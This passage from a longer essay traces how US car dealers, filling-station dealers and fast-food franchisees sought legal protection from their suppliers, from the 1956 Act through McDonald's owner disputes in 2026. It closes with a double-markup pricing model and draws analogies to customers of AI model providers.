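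Courts then set a high standard for coercion. In a 1965 case, a judge held that Ford had not coerced a dealer when it insisted on unnecessary salesmen and mechanics and criticised the dealer based on unsound sales quotas. In *Fabert Motors v. Ford* (1966), an appeal court held that a manufacturer does not coerce a dealer by threatening to do what the contract already allows. Chaifetz objected that applying this rule to contracts a manufacturer could end at will would defeat the Act. Anthropic's standard terms let it end a contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so under *Fabert* a threat to do so would clearly not be coercion.

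A dealer named Kotula, who had sold Fords for 14 years, had much stronger evidence. A Ford representative told him that if he did not want a certain truck, "you don't want to be a Ford dealer". Kotula could not get two cars he had ordered until he took the truck, which he then sold at a loss. Ford's file held no complaint about his performance before this incident. Two years later, the same representative recommended ending the franchise, and Ford did. A jury found for Kotula, but an appeal court ruled for Ford in 1964 because he had not proved that Ford ended the franchise over the truck. The court also required him to show bad faith by the committee of senior Ford executives that had reviewed the decision, but a dealer could hardly ever get evidence of that.

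Martin listed 18 decisions under the Act by 1963 and found that manufacturers had won "practically every case". His list includes procedural rulings and counts some disputes twice, so it can't be used to calculate a meaningful win rate. Only one of the cases had reached the question of damages. In that case, a jury awarded a Rambler dealer named Garvin $20,000. The trial judge thought the evidence could support $22,500 for actual losses and another $18,000 for a year's future profit, based on the $3,000 Garvin had earned in his last two months. An appeal court reversed the jury's award in 1963.

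No appeals court ruled for a dealer until *Volkswagen Interamericana v. Rohlsen* in 1966, ten years after the Act. A distributor's executives had demanded a one-third share in a new business that would replace the dealer's own. The court distinguished demands that benefit only the manufacturer, such as taking unwanted stock, from those that could help both sides, such as improving service. Chaifetz thought this distinction finally gave dealers a usable test.

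Even a dealer who won damages might already have gone out of business after losing the franchise. An appeal court recognised this in *Bateman v. Ford* (1962) and held that judges could order a manufacturer to keep supplying a dealer while the case went on. The dealer, Bateman, then failed to show bad faith and did not get the order.

### What manufacturers conceded without losing in court

Stewart Macaulay, a contracts professor, studied this conflict in his 1966 book *Law and the Balance of Power*. Austin (1967), in *Book Review*, summarises the book's account of five stages. Dealers first sued for breach of contract and lost, because courts would not read a duty of good faith into the agreements. They then tried to bargain through their associations, with little success. Next they turned to politics, which produced the 1956 Act and the state laws. In the fourth stage, manufacturers made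 concessions of their own. In the fifth, litigation under the new statutes proved disappointing.

The concessions helped dealers much more than anything they won in court under the Act. Manufacturers added safeguards to the process of cancelling a franchise, gave dealers more ways to complain, and revised their agreements. Macaulay argues that pressure to change formal rules can produce informal procedures even when the resulting rules are weak. After two sets of hostile hearings, manufacturers had good reason to settle more complaints privately, since the next law might be stricter.

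The Kotula case shows how limited such procedures can be. Ford's review committee should have protected Kotula from a representative with a grudge, but it approved his termination even though the file that led to it contained falsified reports. The court then treated the committee's approval as evidence for Ford. An internal appeal for customers suspended by a model provider would probably correct some honest mistakes, but it could also make the remaining decisions harder to challenge unless someone outside the company had a say in the result.

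### Why dealers turned to the states

Antitrust law forbade dealers from jointly refusing to order cars until terms improved. Dealers' Choice, a dealers' trade magazine, says that dealers were also too weak to negotiate individually, so they went to their state governments. Antitrust law does allow competitors to lobby together. As Dealers' Choice notes, the Supreme Court has held that private groups may petition a legislature for a law even if the law would restrict competition.

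Dealers had an advantage in state politics because every state legislator had dealers nearby, while General Motors had factories in only a few states. When the Illinois Senate debated Senate Bill 1002, a dealer bill, its sponsor mentioned "their dealers that operate in all of our districts". According to the Illinois Automobile Dealers Association, his colleague Senator Johns said that his own family had built a quarter-million-dollar dealership, only for another to open about six miles away. Nevada Legislature records show that at a 1977 hearing, one senator warned he might have to abstain because he did sizeable business with dealers.

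Two dealer funds also started in 1975. One was NADA's political fund, which received more than $1 million from dealers in its first full year. The other gave dealers legal and financial help in disputes with manufacturers.

About 20 states had laws on the relationship between dealers and manufacturers by the mid-1960s. Many more states passed such laws in that decade and the next, and eventually every state had them.

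### Massachusetts in 1970

The Massachusetts law that took effect on 1 January 1971 covered only about 800 dealers, but Brown (1971), in *A Bill of Rights for Auto Dealers*, called it the first in the country with such a wide scope. It forbade a manufacturer to end or refuse to renew a dealership without due cause, and banned any conduct that was "arbitrary, in bad faith, or unconscionable". Under the 1956 Act, Kotula had to prove that Ford had coerced him and that the coercion had cost him his franchise, whereas under a good-cause rule like this one the two sides argue over whether the manufacturer's reason was good enough. The rule also weakens threats. A representative can still tell a dealer that he will lose the franchise if he refuses an unwanted truck, but both know that the refusal is unlikely to be due cause.

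The law also dealt with warranty work, which dealers had long complained about. A manufacturer promises the buyer free repairs, the dealer carries them out, and the manufacturer decides what to pay the dealer. In a Tennessee lawsuit, a Ford representative reportedly testified that the company paid 35% less for this work than dealers charged their ordinary customers for the same repairs. If a repair costs a dealer $80 and normally sells for $100, a 35% discount means the manufacturer pays $65 and the dealer loses $15. A dealer who refuses the work risks losing the franchise. Payment could also be slow, and Brown repeats a claim that one manufacturer had held up 800,000 warranty claims to improve its interim profit. State laws commonly tie the warranty rate to what the dealer charges other customers, so the manufacturer can no longer set it alone.

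Car owners also had an interest in manufacturers paying dealers fairly for warranty repairs. Dealers who lost money on these repairs sometimes left the car in the lot for a few days and then falsely told the owner that the work was done. Fair payment removes much of the reason to cheat this way. This argument for dealer protection is better than most because customers gain as well as dealers.

Individual dealers were still cautious. A luxury-car dealer with more than 25 years in business told Brown confidentially that he had refused truckloads of damaged cars until the factory agreed to an independent appraisal and promised to pay. The Massachusetts law gave dealers a right of free association, which made it safer to organise. Political attention could also help. In December 1969 Chevrolet's sales manager told all Chevrolet dealers to do warranty work only if the customer asked for it, except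 for safety defects. General Motors relaxed the instruction within six weeks of issuing it, after learning that a dealer had complained to Senator Philip Hart.

General Motors announced changes to its standard dealer contract in December 1970, a month before the Massachusetts law took effect. Brown had no doubt that this law and narrower ones in other states had caused the revision. He strongly supported franchisees, and the timing alone does not prove him right. But his explanation is plausible, because New York and Delaware had also passed laws that year, and a manufacturer with dealers in every state has good reason to prefer a single contract. If he was right, a state with fewer than 3% of the country's dealers helped change the terms for all of them. Model providers also use standard terms, so a state law protecting their customers could have effects well beyond that state.

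### Closing the other routes

A manufacturer that cannot easily terminate a dealer can punish it in other ways. In WardsAuto's *Lawyers Debate Dealer Laws*, a lawyer for dealers said that when a dealer refused a demand, manufacturers used to threaten to put a competing dealer "two blocks from you". The 1956 Act did not protect dealers from this, because courts allowed a manufacturer to set up another dealership nearby. Many states responded by giving existing dealers a right to protest new dealerships near them.

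California's version went to the US Supreme Court in *New Motor Vehicle Board v. Orrin W. Fox* (1978). A manufacturer that wanted to open or move a dealership had to notify dealers of the same make within about ten miles. If one protested, the manufacturer had to wait until a state board held a hearing and decided whether there was good cause to block the plan. General Motors wanted to open a Buick dealership in Pasadena, to be run by the Orrin W. Fox Company, and to move a Chevrolet dealership to another town. Nearby dealers protested. General Motors and the two firms that had hoped to open at the new sites argued that the state denied them due process by stopping them before any hearing, and that it let private businesses restrain trade.

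The Court upheld the law, ruling that a state could delay a new dealership while investigating the effects, and that antitrust law did not apply because the restraint was the state's own policy. Dealers' Choice quotes the Court as saying that the law aimed to prevent added competition that would be "injurious to the existing franchisees and to the public interest". If the dealers had agreed among themselves to keep Fox out of Pasadena, they would have been in serious legal trouble, but the statute let them ask a public board to do it. Fox was also a small business, so in this case a law meant to protect dealers from General Motors protected some of them from another dealer.

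Manufacturers can also put pressure on dealers by forcing them to invest. The 1956 Act allowed General Motors to end the franchise of a Chevrolet dealer named Woodard because he had not provided adequate premises after about 18 months of requests. Such a demand may be reasonable, since a shabby showroom can hurt the brand. But the dealer pays for the building, and if he later falls out with the manufacturer, the larger investment makes him easier to threaten. Many states now limit how often a manufacturer can require a renovation, for example to once in ten years. Rules against shipping cars and parts that a dealer has not ordered, like the one in the Illinois bill, similarly limit forced investment in stock.

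Dealers also wanted assurance that manufacturers would not compete with them. A manufacturer with its own showroom could undercut a dealer or keep the most popular models for itself. Dealers' Choice calls bans on such showrooms the "absolute centerpiece" of dealers' protection, and argues that dealers invested on the understanding that manufacturers would not become their competitors. An application developer whose provider starts selling a rival product could make a very similar argument.

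Most states have had such bans since about the 1970s, according to the Consumer Federation of America, which argues that they are not in consumers' interest. When the internet made it easy to sell cars without a showroom, dealers pressed states to tighten the bans and enforce them more strictly. Texas stopped CarOrder.com, a Texas company, from selling cars online in the state, even though it was not a manufacturer.

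### The terminations of 2009

State law protected dealers when a manufacturer wanted to end a few franchises, but it helped little when General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009 and decided to drop more than 2,000 dealers. Federal bankruptcy law lets a failing company reject contracts it no longer wants, and it overrides state law. In June 2009, a bankruptcy judge allowed Chrysler to close 789 dealerships regardless of what state law required.

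Dealers went back to Congress. In December the House passed a spending bill with a provision that let the rejected dealers challenge their rejection before an arbitrator. *Political Power in the Auto Industry* (Buchanan, 2009) noted that the provision had nothing to do with spending. It became law the same month. The arbitrator had to weigh the economic interests of the dealer, the manufacturer and the public, and could order the manufacturer to take the dealer back.

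In March 2010, before the hearings, General Motors offered to reinstate 661 of the dealers that had asked for arbitration. Chrysler fought more of its cases and won most of those that reached a decision. As in the 1950s, many dealers therefore got more from a concession made under pressure than they would have from a ruling.

The dealers won a federal law within months of losing their contracts, which is strong evidence of their political power. It is weaker evidence of what an ordinary group of customers could do, because the government had just rescued both companies and owned most of General Motors. That gave members of Congress unusual influence over the companies, and every closed dealership was in some member's district.

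### Tesla and Scout

Tesla has never had franchised dealers in the United States and sells cars through its own stores and website. It was unclear under the older laws whether a manufacturer without franchised dealers could do this. A ban on manufacturers competing with their own dealers protects people who have invested in a franchise. It is much less obvious why the ban should apply to a manufacturer that has no dealers to exploit.

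The Massachusetts dealer association sued Tesla under the state's 1970 law, and in 2014 the state's highest court dismissed the case. It held that the law protected dealers from unfair treatment by their own manufacturer but gave them no right to sue a different manufacturer for competing with them. Other states took the dealers' side. Michigan tightened its law in 2014 to keep Tesla from selling directly, then settled with the company in 2020 on terms that let it deliver and service cars there. Texas still did not let Tesla sell directly to buyers in the state after the company built a factory there.

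In a letter to the FTC that Dealers' Choice reprinted, NADA's leaders defended the bans as promoting competition, safety and accountability for consumers. The original argument was about dealers' investments, and it does not work well against Tesla. At a workshop discussed in Dealers' Choice (2016), several speakers argued that dealers and manufacturers were now effectively equals and could settle their differences by contract. The magazine replied that manufacturers still had so many kinds of leverage that the imbalance would never end. Both sides may be partly right, because some dealers now own many showrooms and employ good lawyers, while a dealer with a single franchise still depends on one supplier.

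Volkswagen, which has hundreds of American dealers, revived an old American brand, Scout, as a separate company and announced in October 2024 that Scout would sell its trucks and sport-utility vehicles directly to the public. Many of Volkswagen's dealers had expected to sell these vehicles. Dealers in Florida sued in early 2025, and California's dealer association sued that April. They argued that a manufacturer should not be able to avoid its obligations to dealers by putting a new brand in a new subsidiary. Scout maintained that it was a new company with no franchisees, much like Tesla. The dealers face the same danger as when General Motors shortened its contracts. If Scout's structure is lawful, any manufacturer could keep its old promises to its dealers while selling its most attractive new models without them.

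## Why franchisees won less than car dealers

A car dealer is a kind of franchisee, but since the 1950s the word has mostly meant someone who runs a restaurant, hotel or shop under a larger company's brand. That company, the franchisor, licenses its name and methods. The franchisee pays for the business, gives the franchisor a share of sales and follows a manual that can be extremely detailed. *Control without Responsibility* (Callaci, 2018) mentions a Mexican food chain whose manual began by telling franchisees to put the key in the door, open it and turn on the light.

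In the 1960s, franchisees began asking for the kind of protection car dealers had. They depended on their franchisors at least as heavily as dealers did on manufacturers, and they eventually far outnumbered dealers. Yet about half the states still do little to protect franchisees once they have signed, and Congress has passed termination laws only for car dealers and filling station franchisees.

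### Disclosure law and relationship law

The Federal Trade Commission's Franchise Rule, in force since October 1979, requires franchisors to give buyers a disclosure document with 23 items before they sign. The document covers the fees, the franchisor's accounts and the contract itself. *Franchise Registration*, a legal guide, traces this approach to federal securities law, which lets a company sell even a bad investment if it describes the investment honestly.

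A relationship law governs what happens after the sale. It may limit the franchisor's reasons for ending or refusing to renew a franchise, and it may restrict encroachment, which means opening another outlet close enough to take an existing franchisee's customers. A disclosure law allows a clause that lets the franchisor end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, as long as the buyer had a chance to read it. A relationship law that requires good cause for termination overrides that clause.

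Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) counts 15 states with their own franchise registration or disclosure statutes. Rosen, Salis and Marzocco (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, report that about half the states regulate the franchise relationship, and that many of these let franchisees sue. Individual franchisees cannot sue under the federal rule. Callaci gives a lower figure of 18 states with relationship laws in 2004, only eight of which gave franchisees a chance to correct a breach before termination. He adds that most of the 18 required only advance notice, which understates the protection in New Jersey and several other states that require good cause. By any of these counts, franchisees did worse than car dealers, whom every state protects.

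Disclosure also works less well than it should. *The Balance of Power in Franchising* (Atz, Eliason and colleagues, 2026) compared franchisees' survey answers with their own chains' disclosure documents. Three-quarters of the franchisees said they had an exclusive territory, but nearly all belonged to chains that reserved the right to compete with them there. At most 1.2% of the people contacted replied, and unhappy franchisees may have been more likely to do so. That matters less for this finding, because unhappiness is unlikely to make people overrate their contracts. Some respondents may have had older contracts with better terms, though most were fairly new franchisees.

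Disclosure can even hurt a franchisee in court. According to Callaci, franchisors valued disclosure partly because a franchisee who had received it in full could no longer claim to have been forced into a one-sided contract. Model providers already publish their standard terms, so a disclosure law would help their customers mainly by covering what those terms leave out, such as whose requests a provider serves first when computing power runs short.

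### What franchisees won

New Jersey's Franchise Practices Act of 1971 forbids a franchisor to end or refuse to renew a franchise without good cause, which it defines as the franchisee's failure to comply substantially with the contract. A franchisor that wants a different owner or the site for itself does not have good cause. Washington's law of the same year combined disclosure requirements with a list of franchisees' rights. Under that law, a franchisor that refuses to renew must pay for the stock and equipment the franchisee bought from it. It must also pay for the goodwill of the business, unless it gives a year's notice and lets the franchisee compete afterwards.

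The Wisconsin Fair Dealership Law of 1974 covers many kinds of dealers as well as franchisees. A supplier needs good cause even to substantially change a dealer's competitive circumstances, so it cannot avoid the law by keeping the contract in force but making it worthless. A dealer normally gets 90 days' notice and 60 days to correct the problem.

These laws would probably not protect most application developers. *Franchise Relationship Laws*, a chart of the state statutes as of 2015, sorts them by whether each one's definition of a franchise includes a trademark licence, a marketing plan or community of interest, and a fee. A start-up that sells a legal drafting tool under its own name pays OpenAI a fee but does not trade under OpenAI's brand. A firm that resells access to Claude under the Claude name might come closer to meeting the definition.

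Iowa went further in 1992 with a law that covered termination, renewal and encroachment and applied to contracts already in force. McDonald's and Holiday Inns challenged the law, and federal courts held that Iowa could not apply it to contracts they had signed before it passed. The legislature later softened it. Franchise contracts often run for ten or twenty years, so a law that applies only to new ones takes a long time to have much effect. This would be less of a problem for AI customers, because providers revise their standard terms every few months.

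In 2014, California's legislature passed SB 610, which would have let a franchisor terminate a franchise only for a "substantial and material" breach. Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it, asked for a better account of how widespread the problem was, and urged the two sides to work together. They did, and AB 525 became law in 2015. Its standard is somewhat weaker, since a franchisor can terminate a franchisee who fails to comply substantially with the contract and does not correct the failure after being given at least 60 days to do so. But a franchisor that terminates unlawfully must pay the franchisee the fair market value of the business. Although the veto delayed and weakened the protection, franchisees still ended up with one of the stronger state laws.

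Filling-station dealers won a federal law, the Petroleum Marketing Practices Act of 1978, which lists the grounds on which an oil company may end or refuse to renew a station's franchise and usually requires 90 days' notice. Under the Act, a dealer can get a court order keeping the station open during the case more easily than in most lawsuits. Bateman had sought that kind of order against Ford. The oil companies gained too, because the Act overrides state termination laws that differ from it.

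Congress acted after the fuel shortages of 1973 and 1974, which had made oil companies very unpopular. Maryland had already barred refiners from running their own stations, after a state survey found that such stations received preferential treatment during the shortages. The Supreme Court upheld that ban in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978).

The federal Act did not stop oil companies from making a dealer's terms worse. In *Mac's Shell v. Shell Oil* (2010), dealers in Massachusetts argued that Shell had in effect terminated them by ending a rent subsidy. The Supreme Court held that a dealer who still runs the station cannot claim termination under the Act. A rule about termination does little to limit prices, which many customers of model providers worry about most.

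Franchise contracts have also become more restrictive for franchisees. Atz and colleagues analysed about 46,000 disclosure documents from 4,500 chains. The share of chains that grant exclusive territories fell from a majority in 2009 to around 20% in 2024, while the share that stop former franchisees from competing rose from about 80% to 90%. Atz and colleagues mostly counted clauses that restrict franchisees and left out some that may help them, such as advertising paid for by the chain. They did look for signs that franchisees got something in return, such as lower fees or faster growth, and found none. They could not observe franchisees' profits, which would have been the best test.

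The law has changed only in minor ways since then. The FTC asked for comments on franchising in 2023 and, according to its *Franchise Issue Spotlight*, received more than 2,200. In July 2024 it warned franchisors about several practices, including contract clauses that deter franchisees from talking to the government. Mondaq (2024) noted that the warning came with no new enforcement action and objected that the FTC had relied on unverified complaints. Lewitt Hackman's *Stronger Franchisee Protections Emerging in 2026 State Laws* describes a California law that requires franchise brokers to register, and a bill, which had not left committee, on how franchisors spend the fees they collect. State securities regulators issued an advisory in 2025 urging closer scrutiny of clauses that stop former franchisees from competing, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig expected more such pressure in 2026.

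### The franchisors' lobby

Franchisors organised early. Facundo (2026), reviewing Callaci's book *Chains of Command*, writes that the founder of Dunkin' Donuts and others formed the International Franchise Association in 1959 to protect franchisors from antitrust enforcement and organised labour. Callaci found that the franchisees' own groups mostly appeared in the public record one year and vanished the next, while the franchisors' association was the only group present throughout two decades of hearings and lawsuits.

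An early success involved the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that backs loans to small firms. It had refused to help franchisees because their franchisors controlled them too closely to count them as independent. In 1966 it held a hearing on whether to change this rule, and the franchisors' association advised it on whom to invite. Philip Zeidman, the agency's general counsel and later the association's Washington counsel (1970 to 2016), conceded that the hearing was inadequate because most participants were franchisors or their representatives. He recommended the change anyway, and the agency made it. Franchisees gained access to loans, but the government also accepted that they were independent however tightly their franchisors controlled them.

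Senator Philip Hart introduced a bill on franchise termination and renewal in 1967 and a revised version in 1969. Representative Abner Mikva's 1976 bill had 109 co-sponsors, a number Zeidman called almost unheard of. None of these bills passed. The association took credit for defeating Hart's bill, but lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence to the members who pay them.

The association also offered legislators an alternative. It drafted a model disclosure law, helped states pass versions of it, and urged the FTC to take the same approach. Established franchisors disliked the swindlers who sold worthless franchises, and disclosure laws targeted those swindlers without restricting termination clauses. The laws also let legislators say they had done something about franchising. Model providers could make a similar offer, such as agreeing to report how they treat customers to avoid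 limits on what they may do.

In 1976, New Jersey's legislature considered a bill that would have made franchisors responsible for what happened inside their chains. According to Callaci, the legislature limited the bill to the car industry after intense lobbying by the association.

Franchisees did better in court for a while. In *Siegel v. Chicken Delight*, a federal court ruled in 1970 that a franchisor could not require franchisees to buy supplies from it as a condition of using its name. By the mid-1970s almost every large fast-food chain had faced a similar antitrust suit. But franchisors switched to lists of approved suppliers and took their income as a percentage of sales, so franchisees escaped the forced purchases without gaining much independence. In 1977 the Supreme Court made most restrictions in franchise contracts easier to defend. Three franchisors' groups were the only outsiders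 to file briefs in that case.

### How franchisee associations work

Many chains have an internal advisory council, which franchisees elect and the franchisor consults. The council gives franchisees regular access to executives, but the franchisor decides whether to follow its advice. An independent franchisee association collects its own dues, hires its own lawyers and can criticise the company in public. Burger King, Wendy's, Subway and Tim Hortons have independent associations, according to QSR Magazine, but they seem to be rare across the industry. Atz and colleagues found that very few chains recognise one in their disclosure documents, and that over 60% state that they have none.

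Franchisees have less reason to pay dues to an association because a franchisor that relaxes a demand usually does so for everyone, including those who paid nothing. NADA partly solved this problem for car dealers by selling products such as its used-car price guide. Franchisee associations have also disagreed about what franchisees are. *It's Traumatic to Consider Myself an Employee*, a historical paper, describes franchisees as not clearly entrepreneurs, investors, or employees. An association that sees its members as small businesses will ask for different laws from one that sees them as workers.

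Laws in New Jersey, Washington, California, Illinois, Iowa and other states make it safer for franchisees to join together by forbidding franchisors to stop them. None of these provisions requires a franchisor to recognise a franchisee association or negotiate with it, whereas the Wagner Act required employers to bargain with unions. US antitrust law also prevents franchisees from bargaining collectively over their terms, which Australia now allows.

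A franchisor can punish an active member of a franchisee association without mentioning the association, by inspecting the restaurant more often or refusing a request to open another. The franchisee must then prove the motive, and Kotula's case against Ford shows how hard that is. A right of association therefore protects franchisees better where the law also requires good cause for termination. Secrecy clauses also make organising harder. About 40% of chains in Atz and colleagues' data disclose that some franchisees have signed confidentiality agreements limiting what they can tell prospective buyers.

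### McDonald's and the National Owners Association

In 2018 McDonald's was pressing its American franchisees to remodel their restaurants around ordering kiosks. About 400 franchisees met that October to form an independent group, the National Owners Association (NOA), and many pledged $200 each, as Restaurant Dive reported. If all 400 paid, they raised $80,000, less than the cost of remodelling one restaurant. More than 1,200 people came to the second meeting in December. The NOA complained about falling profits, the cost of remodelling and a shift of decisions from local owners to headquarters.

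McDonald's gave way on the remodeling deadline within weeks. Restaurant Business' *McDonald's to give operators more time on remodels* reported that owners could wait until 2022, but that the company would cut its contribution from 55% to 40% for some later work. At the lower rate, an owner would pay $60,000 more for a $400,000 remodel. A Bloomberg analyst called the delay a response to franchisees' concerns, according to BloombergQuint's *McDonald's Franchisees Gain Steam With Remodels, Large Meeting*. Over the following year, owners also got more control over which items they sold at all-day breakfast, and a shorter late-night menu.

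Franchisees' largest gain with a known value came in 2021. In December 2020, McDonald's had told owners by email that they owed $68 million for past technology costs, or $423 a month per restaurant. The email also announced a contribution to a tuition programme and the end of a subsidy for Happy Meals. In a vote, 95% of owners backed a pause in non-essential communication with the company, which was legally much safer than withholding payment together. The two sides first settled the disputes over tuition and Happy Meals. The technology dispute had threatened to end in court, but McDonald's had its auditor review the fee and then cut it by about $42 million, Restaurant Business reported.

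That saving was roughly $17,500 for each of about 2,400 owners, or nearly 90 times the $200 pledge. Owners who had paid nothing saved as much per restaurant. The NOA deserves only part of the credit, because the National Franchisee Leadership Alliance, the company's elected advisory body, also argued the owners' case and called the evidence "irrefutable". An internal council can apparently work when almost every franchisee supports it.

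Owners have had less success against rules about who may keep a restaurant. In 2022 McDonald's announced tougher standards for its franchisees. The Leadership Alliance asked for a delay, and owners in an NOA poll said they lacked confidence in the company's chief executive, according to Baystreet.ca's *Major Changes to McDonalds Franchise System Rejected*. McDonald's introduced the standards anyway. The next year the NOA, which had more than 1,000 members but still no official recognition, took its complaints to the FTC. Restaurant Business reported that people in the industry believed the NOA had also influenced new rules in Arkansas. McDonald's answered the complaints by pointing out that average cash flow per restaurant had risen 35% since 2018.

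The NOA also warned that McDonald's controlled restaurants so closely that the law might treat it as a joint employer of their staff. That would make the company answerable to workers it does not formally employ, which franchisors have feared since the 1960s. But Restaurant Business noted that the NOA opposed legislation that would have made joint-employer status more likely. Franchisees who employ workers share their franchisor's interest in limiting labour law, so they lose the unions as allies.

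Since January 2026 McDonald's has graded owners on whether their prices offer good value. It insists that owners still set their own prices, but their scores on its standards help decide whether they can expand or renew. The conflict arises partly because McDonald's earns a share of sales. It charges a service fee of 4% of sales, plus rent that Restaurant Business' *With its new value standard, McDonald's makes another big change* puts at 18% or more in some cases. Suppose a restaurant that pays McDonald's 22% of sales sells 1,000 meals at $10, and each costs $4 to make. McDonald's receives $2,200 and the owner has $3,800 left for wages and everything else. If cutting the price to $9 brings in 15% more orders, McDonald's receives $2,277 but the owner has only $3,473 left.

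In a survey of 20 randomly chosen franchisees, all 20 opposed the new standards. Franchise New Zealand's *McDonald's franchisees push back on new standards* reports that this was the first unanimous answer in the survey's history of more than 20 years. With a sample that small, up to about one in seven of all franchisees could still have approved. The NOA published a 15-point Franchisees' Bill of Rights, including a right to set prices without intimidation, but the standards stayed in force. Customers unhappy with high burger prices had little reason to side with the owners.

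McDonald's and its franchisees had not settled a new dispute over remodelling by late November 2026. McDonald's wants upgrades that would cost an estimated $800,000 per American restaurant, or up to $1.2 million with the remodels already scheduled. In September it outlined about $8.5 billion in support for franchisees. QSR Web's *McDonald's franchisees push back against $800K restaurant upgrades* (2026) reported that owners still want to know more about the likely returns before they commit. IBTimes UK's *McDonald's Franchisees May Push To Cut $800,000 NEXT Upgrade Costs by 20-40%* (2026) reported that an analyst expected them to seek cuts of 20% to 40%, or $160,000 to $320,000 per restaurant.

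McDonald's has tended to compromise when it needed franchisees to spend money or accept a disputed bill, but has held firm when it could enforce a rule simply by refusing to renew their franchises. If the same pattern holds for AI, customers would have less to bargain with, because a provider can release a new model or change its usage rules without first asking them to pay for anything.

### Which conditions mattered

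The table compares the three groups on seven conditions that might explain their results.

| Condition | Car dealers | Filling-station dealers | Fast-food franchisees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large sunk investment | Yes, about $118,000 each in 1956 | Varied, since many rented the station from the oil company | Yes, $1 million to $2.2 million to open a McDonald's |
| Similar interests | Strong | Strong | Strong within a chain, weak between chains |
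| Local political weight | Strong, with a lasting national association | Strong in the 1970s | Outlets everywhere, but mostly short-lived associations |
| Few suppliers | Three made about 90% of cars | A limited number of large oil companies | One for each franchisee, but thousands of chains overall |
| Protection from reprisal | Weak until state laws required good cause | Federal limits on termination from 1978 | Depends on the state |
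| Public grievance | Poor warranty repairs | Fuel shortages | Fraudulent sales of franchises |
| Forum able to bind the supplier | State boards and courts | Federal courts | Courts in some states, private arbitration in about 60% of all franchise chains |

The size of their investments cannot explain why car dealers won more than franchisees. The average dealer's 1956 investment would be roughly $1.4 million today, which is within the range for a McDonald's. The size of an investment probably affects whether people want protection more than whether they get it.

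Having businesses in every district is not enough either. The US census counted 498,234 franchise establishments in 2017, far more than there have ever been car dealerships. But franchisees lacked an organisation that lasted from one bill to the next, and the cases support the need for one more strongly than any other condition. It is less certain whether their associations failed because they were short-lived, or broke up because members stopped paying after a defeat.

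Having similar interests and few suppliers also seems to help, but these cases don't show how much each one matters. Dealers faced three big manufacturers with similar contracts, so one law could deal with most of their complaints. A hotel owner and a hamburger franchisee have different suppliers and less in common. AI customers have few suppliers, as car dealers do, but their businesses vary, as franchisees' do, so they would be a good test of which condition matters more.

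Protection from reprisal cannot be necessary at the start, because dealers won their first laws while manufacturers could still drop them almost at will. It may matter more for keeping an association together. A binding forum is usually a result of a successful campaign, so it cannot explain the success, but it does affect how much franchisees gain. They cannot enforce the FTC's rule in court, and they have gained much less from it than New Jersey franchisees have from a state law they can sue under.

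How much a public grievance matters is mostly a guess. Fuel shortages clearly helped filling-station dealers, and fraud in franchise sales led to a law about those sales. But legislators pass many laws without a public outcry, and the public never cared much about car dealers' complaints about unwanted cars. The table also leaves out the strength of the opposition, which mattered in New Jersey in 1976 and probably in Congress.

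Three cases are too few to establish how much each of the seven conditions matters, and the records are also incomplete. A failed campaign may leave only a few old newsletters, without the statutes and court decisions that a successful one produces. Some McDonald's franchisees formed a McDonald's Operators Association in the 1970s, which John Love describes in *McDonald's: Behind the Arches*, but Fortune (2019) mistakenly reported that franchisees had created an independent group "for the first time in the company's history".

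## What dealer and franchise protection cost consumers

Car dealers won far more protection than franchisees did, and car buyers may have paid for part of it. Stigler objected that a strong middleman might share a strong supplier's profit without lowering prices. Some kinds of protection raise car prices and others can lower them, so whether his objection holds for dealers depends on which kind they won.

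### Two markups on one product

Suppose a manufacturer spends $20 on each unit of a product and sells it through retailers, whose only cost is the wholesale price. The retail price *P* determines how many units, *Q*, the public buys:

*P = 100 − Q*

At $60 people buy 40 units, and at $80 they buy 20.

When many retailers compete, they undercut one another until the retail price equals the wholesale price, *w*. The manufacturer then earns *w* − 20 on each of 100 − *w* units:

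*manufacturer's profit = (w − 20) × (100 − w)*

It earns nothing at $20, where it has no margin, or at $100, where nobody buys. Its profit peaks halfway between, so it charges consumers $60.

Now suppose a law gives one retailer the local market to itself. Its profit is (*P* − *w*) × (100 − *P*), which is highest when *P* is halfway between the wholesale price and $100. At any given wholesale price, it sells half as many units as competing retailers would. This halves the manufacturer's profit at every wholesale price, so $60 is still the most profitable wholesale price. The retailer adds $20, and consumers pay $80.

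If the protected retailer can bargain the wholesale price down to $20, it charges halfway between $20 and $100, so consumers are back to paying $60. Competing retailers with the same wholesale price would have to pass the whole reduction on to consumers.

| Retailers | Wholesale price | Retail price | Units sold | Manufacturer's profit | Retailers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, competing | $60 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $0 |
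| One, protected | $60 | $80 | 20 | $800 | $400 |
| One, protected, with a bargained price | $20 | $60 | 40 | $0 | $1,600 |
| Many, competing, with a bargained price | $20 | $20 | 80 | $0 | $0 |

Limits on entry and lower supply prices therefore have opposite effects on consumers. The protected retailer that bargains for a lower wholesale price illustrates Stigler's objection, because it takes the manufacturer's whole profit while consumers pay the same price as when retailers competed. Competing retailers that bargain for a lower wholesale price are closer to Galbraith's story about Sears. A wholesale price of $20 would leave the manufacturer nothing to cover the cost of designing the product, so real bargained prices would be higher.

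An association of competing AI apps would likewise help the public by winning cheaper access to models and hurt it by keeping new apps out.

In this model, forcing unwanted stock on a protected retailer is good for consumers. If the manufacturer makes the retailer take 40 units at $60 each, the retailer has to charge $60 to sell them all, so it makes no profit. Similarly, the FTC found in 1939 that dealers on average made no operating profit on new cars.

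### What entry limits did to car prices

In *The Effect of State Entry Regulation on Retail Automobile Markets* (1986), Rogers counted 36 states that passed laws between 1963 and 1984 restricting new dealerships near existing dealers of the same make. He was a staff economist at the FTC and wrote the study partly to improve on two earlier ones.

In the first study, published in 1982, the economist R. L. Smith compared states in 1954 and 1972. He found that states with stricter dealer laws had fewer dealers, fewer sales and higher prices, but only after the 1956 Act. He measured price as dealers' total revenue divided by the number of new cars registered, so a state whose residents bought larger cars would appear to have higher prices. He also used a 1979 list of state laws for both years.

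E. W. Eckard's 1985 study used much better data, General Motors' records of what 5,717 Chevrolet dealers had paid and charged for seven models in 1978. Eckard found that prices were about 1% higher in states that limited the entry of new dealers.

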